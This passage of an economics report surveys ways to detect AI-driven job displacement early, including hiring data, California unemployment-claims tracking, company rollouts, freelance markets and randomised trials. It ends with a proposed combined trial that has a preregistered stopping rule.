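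Anthropic also tracks which occupations people enter. Each month, about 2% of workers aged 22 to 25 start a job in an unexposed occupation, and that share has stayed steady. The share starting a job in the most exposed occupations each month has fallen by about half a percentage point in total. The two rates diverged in 2024, and workers over 25 showed no similar decline. The fall is barely statistically significant, and some of the young people who did not enter these occupations may have stayed in their old jobs or returned to education. Fortune (2026) reports, however, that Anthropic's July 2026 update again found no relative rise in unemployment among exposed workers.

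Hires into occupations exposed to AI are probably the best early indicator of displacement in existing surveys. But they are no better than employment at isolating the effect of AI, because higher interest rates also reduce hiring before they reduce employment.

### Unemployment claims

Data on unemployment benefit claims are available even sooner. California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) counts new claims in the state by how exposed each person's last occupation is to AI. The figures for October 2026 came out on 12 November.

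In *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (2026), Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues tested the tracker on six large employers that had publicly attributed mass layoffs to AI. Unemployment claims from these employers' workers were steady at around 100 a week, then jumped in the week of the layoffs, especially in occupations highly exposed to AI. About 58% of the affected workers claimed benefits within ten weeks.

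The test shows that the tracker responds to large layoffs in exposed jobs, but not that it can distinguish layoffs caused by AI from others, because the same firms could have dismissed the same people after losing a contract. To test that, the researchers would also need to examine layoffs clearly unrelated to AI. The lab acknowledges in *Frequently Asked Questions about the California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) that no dataset can establish whether AI caused a particular job loss.

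Moderate layoffs could also go unnoticed in the statewide total. In October, the three-month average of claims from highly exposed occupations fell by about 700 to 49,800, which the lab considers an ordinary fluctuation. A rise of the same size would look just as ordinary, but if 58% of people who lose their jobs file a claim, it would mean about 1,200 extra layoffs a month.

So far Hyman and colleagues have found no statewide surge, but they have found increases in some groups. Monthly claims from people with bachelor's degrees in highly exposed occupations rose from about 13,000 in November 2022 to over 22,000 in July 2023, and were still about 16,000 in May 2026. The average exposure of claimants in the San Francisco Bay Area also rose, but it began rising months before ChatGPT's release. Hyman and colleagues consider the persistence of these increases hard to explain without AI, though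 a long slump in technology companies could also produce them.

The tracker also misses most freelancers and, like the claims data that Frank and colleagues used, many new graduates. It is therefore better suited to detecting a later stage of displacement, when firms dismiss experienced staff.

### Registers linked to adoption surveys

Denmark's monthly register records hires and departures for all employees, and two teams have linked it to surveys of AI use. Its employment data are good enough to detect displacement early, but a yearly yes-or-no question about AI is too crude a measure of adoption.

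The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. According to Ahn and Carollo, a recent supplement also covers whether AI replaces existing tasks, assists with them or introduces new ones. If surveyors asked the same firms these questions every quarter for each main occupation, economists could check whether hiring fell first in the jobs where firms handed tasks to AI. A slump in a firm's sales would not obviously produce that pattern. But firms still choose when to adopt AI, so economists would have some doubt about the cause even with good adoption data.

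### Rollouts inside companies

A company can remove that doubt by randomly choosing which offices get an AI tool first. Borovičková and Macaluso note that field studies of AI in the workplace find large productivity gains for individual workers but more limited effects on hiring. Productivity can rise within days, but staffing changes only if managers can leave vacancies unfilled, which a short trial may not allow.

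Suppose a company has 200 call centres with 50 workers each and gives 100 of them an automation tool. If 3% of workers leave each month, about 450 will have left each group of centres after three months. Suppose managers replace 90% of those workers at centres without the tool and 80% at centres with it. The standard error of that 10-point difference is about 2.4 points, so the company would almost certainly detect it. By then, total employment would be less than 1% lower at the centres with the tool than at the others. The margin of error would be wider if managers made one decision for a whole centre instead of deciding on each vacancy separately.

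A trial that introduces AI at some of a company's call centres but not others is the most credible way to measure how AI affects staffing at one employer, and it can produce results within months. But companies that agree to a trial may be unusual, and head office may respond by changing hiring at every centre. If head office sends more calls to the centres with AI, the other centres also need fewer people, so comparing the two groups underestimates the job losses. The trial also doesn't measure effects on jobs at competitors.

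Companies can more easily accept a staggered rollout, in which every office eventually gets the tool but in random order, than a trial that permanently withholds it from some offices. But researchers have to get their answer before the last offices receive the tool.

A government could run a similar trial across many firms by awarding AI vouchers by lottery. However, many firms that lost the lottery would use AI anyway. If vouchers raise adoption from 60% to 75%, a 10% effect on adopters becomes a difference of only 1.5 points between winners and losers. Detecting it would take about 44 times as many firms as a trial in which all winners and no losers adopted AI. Vouchers would therefore be more useful for new tools that few firms have, such as agents that can complete long tasks on their own.

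### Bans, outages and price changes

When many users suddenly lose access to AI for reasons unrelated to their business, economists can observe what happens without it. If a support centre handles 12% fewer calls an hour during an outage, it would need about 14% more staff to do the same work without AI. This gives a quick estimate of how much labour AI saves, but it may be too high because employees who rely on AI are out of practice at working without it.

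An AI outage reveals little about jobs because employers don't hire replacements for an interruption of a few hours. Bans last longer, but perhaps still not long enough to affect hiring. When Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in spring 2023, employers had little reason to recruit because access might return at any time. A firm that has already stopped training beginners may not start again even during a long ban, so removing AI does not simply reverse the effect of introducing it.

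A lasting price change gives firms more reason to adjust. If one AI supplier doubled its prices, economists could compare its customers with those of another supplier, much as Adachi and colleagues used robot prices in Japan. Employment at the two groups of firms would need to have followed similar trends beforehand, and the price change could not coincide with the release of a better model. The effect might also be too small to detect, because AI is cheap compared with wages. The heaviest spenders in the Ramp data initially paid about $34 per employee a month, and few firms would hire more workers to avoid a doubling of that cost.

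Events that cut off firms' access to AI are most useful for measuring how much those firms depend on it. When a whole country or region loses access, the comparison also includes effects on local competitors, but there are so few of these cases that other causes are hard to rule out.

### Online freelance markets

Firms can reduce freelance work much faster than they can reduce staff. A client can stop ordering translations within days and owes no severance pay. The online marketplace also records every advertisement, bid and payment. Stevens found that firms cut freelance spending as they bought AI, which suggests that displacement may be detectable early in these markets.

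Researchers can also test for displacement each time a new AI model is released. An image generator should reduce orders for illustrations before it affects bookkeeping, and a better translation model should affect translators first. If demand repeatedly fell only in the category that had just become automatable, a general slump would be an unlikely explanation. That pattern would be better evidence than a single before-and-after comparison around November 2022.

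Freelancers can distort the comparison by switching categories. If illustrators start bidding for web design work, pay falls there too, and web design is no longer an unaffected comparison group. Clients can also move to another marketplace or give the work to employees. Even a clear loss of freelance jobs would not show that payroll jobs will disappear at the same rate, since firms may use freelancers for the short, well-defined tasks that AI does best.

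### Varying the share of adopters across markets

To measure effects on competitors, researchers can randomise twice. They first decide at random what share of firms in each local market will receive an AI tool, then choose the firms at random. Suppose they do this for accounting firms of similar size in many towns and find these changes in employment:

| Share of firms given AI | Firms with AI | Firms without AI | All firms in the town |
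|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 0% |
| One-third | +6% | −6% | −2% |
| Two-thirds | 0% | −12% | −4% |

Comparing towns shows that employment falls as more firms get AI, because those firms take customers from the rest. Looking only within each town could hide this loss, since firms with AI do 12 points better than the others. If the decline continued linearly, employment would fall by 6% once every firm had AI.

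This design measures business stealing more directly than the others here, but it needs many separate markets. A study of fifty thousand firms in five towns would have only five observations of a town's total employment. Firms in different towns also must not compete for the same clients. If clients hire accountants online from anywhere in the country, firms in one town take business from firms in all the others.

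### Limiting false alarms

Checking the data every month raises the chance of a false alarm, just as trying several exposure scores does. If economists ran a test at the 5% level every month for two years, and the results were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 71%. Testing subgroups has the same effect. The California tracker covers 14 regions, so testing each region once would produce at least one false alarm about half the time.

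A simple correction is to divide the 5% among all the planned tests. With 24 monthly tests, an estimate would have to lie about 3.1 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. The minimum detectable effect then grows by about 40%, so the correction reduces false alarms but makes small losses easier to miss. Two thresholds may make sense, a low one for collecting more data and a high one for announcing that AI is displacing workers.

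Researchers need to fix these thresholds, the exposure score and the comparison group before they see the results, so that they cannot pick whichever score or age group crosses a threshold. Partly for this reason, Anthropic published its method before any large effect had appeared. It estimates that it could detect a relative rise in unemployment of about 1 percentage point, and that a rise from 3% to 6% among the most exposed workers, comparable to the Great Recession, should be clearly visible.

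A placebo test applies the same rule to years when AI cannot have been the cause. If a rule meant to give false alarms 5% of the time would have raised one in 9 of the 60 quarters from 2005 to 2019, its real false-alarm rate is closer to 15%, and the threshold is too low. Going by Meng and Chen's comparison, an alarm based on young workers' relative decline in exposed industries would have gone off after 2001 and again in 2008–2009.

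Researchers could avoid those two false alarms by raising the alarm only when older workers in exposed industries keep their jobs, as they have since 2022. But this test would miss displacement if AI began to displace older workers too. Interest rates appear to be less of a concern, because Tucker found in *You're (not) Hired* that hiring in exposed industries does not normally react more strongly than hiring elsewhere to unexpected changes in monetary policy.

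### Totals that comparisons cannot reveal

Comparisons between groups leave out the missing intercept, the effect common to all groups, so only national data include everything AI does to employment. However, it is hard to know what national employment would have been without AI. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued as it did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

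The fall is real, but the estimate of 1.5 million missing jobs depends on the assumed trend. If white-collar job growth would have slowed by 0.3 percentage points a year after 2019 anyway, the estimate drops by about 700,000. The researchers mention interest rates and excessive pandemic hiring as other possible causes.

Ahn and Carollo use a model to estimate the natural rate of unemployment, roughly the rate that remains after removing the ups and downs of the business cycle. They separate lasting changes in each group's job-loss rate (s) and job-finding rate (f) from temporary ones, then enter the lasting changes in the formula s/(s + f). They estimate that the natural rate has risen by about 0.2 percentage points since large language models arrived. A second model, based on how unequal people's chances of finding work have become, attributes a rise of 0.1 to 0.15 points to AI.

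The agreement between the models is only mildly reassuring because both rely on the same survey. Ahn and Carollo describe the uncertainty as considerable, and a slump of several years in exposed industries could look like a permanent change. They also report recent signs of recovery in job finding among the most affected workers. A model of this kind is necessary for a national total, but it cannot give an early warning on its own.

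### A combined design

| Design | Time to a first result | Main weakness | Effects on firms without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hires in household surveys | One or two months | Other shocks to exposed jobs, small samples | Only if they differ between occupations |
| Unemployment claims | About two weeks | Other causes of layoffs, people never hired | Only if they differ between occupations |
| Register with adoption survey | Several months | Growing or shrinking firms choose AI | Distort the comparison |
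| Random rollout in a company | Three months to a year | Few and unusual companies | Not included |
| Ban, outage or price change | Days to months | Too brief, or too small to change staffing | Included if a whole area loses access |
| Freelance marketplace | Days to weeks | Work and workers move elsewhere | Included within the marketplace |
| Random share of firms per market | Six months to two years | Needs many separate markets | Included within each market |

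A country with a register like Denmark's could run a trial that combines the strengths of several designs. It would cover 100 local markets, each made up of one industry in one area, such as accountants in and near one town. In 50 markets chosen at random, a lottery would give two-thirds of firms two years of free access to advanced AI agents, with training. Firms in the other 50 markets would receive no offer but could still buy AI themselves. With 30 firms in each market, 1,000 would receive the offer. At €20,000 per firm, a quarter of the average grant in the Finnish programme, the offers would cost €20 million.

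The register would supply monthly hires, departures and hours by occupation. A survey of all firms in the trial would record AI use and spending on freelancers every quarter. The study would mainly compare total hires into exposed occupations between the two groups of markets, including hires by firms that did not win the lottery. Comparing winners with losers within each market would show how much of the change came from business stealing.

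A calculation with invented but plausible figures suggests that the trial could detect a large effect within six months. Suppose the offer raises the use of AI agents by 50 percentage points among winners, and so by 33 points across their markets. Suppose also that firms using the agents cut exposed employment by 10% over a year by not replacing people who leave. If 2% of workers leave each month, those firms have to cut hiring by about 42%, which lowers hiring in the whole market by 14%. If six-month hiring totals typically vary by 15% between markets, the standard error for hiring is 3 points, and the trial would easily detect a 14% fall. Employment would be only 1.7% lower by then, which the trial would probably not detect if the standard error for employment were 1 point.

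The researchers would publish their stopping rule before the lottery and check the results every six months:

- They raise the alarm if hires are at least 2.5 standard errors lower in the markets with the offer, or 7.5% in this example. Over four checks, the chance of a false alarm is below 3%.
- They stop without a verdict if the difference in AI use between the two groups of markets falls below 25 percentage points, because the trial would soon have less than an 80% chance of detecting the effect.
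- If neither happens, they stop after two years and report the largest loss that the confidence interval allows.

Before the trial, they would apply the first rule to the same markets in 2015–2019 and raise the threshold if the rule produced too many false alarms. After an alarm, they would keep tracking hours and freelance spending for a year to see whether firms had eliminated the work, passed it to outsiders or postponed hiring.

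The trial could not detect a change that affected all 100 markets equally, such as a general fall in hiring because employers expect better AI soon. Researchers would also need to track national hiring by occupation and use the trial's estimates in a model to judge how much of any national decline AI could have caused.
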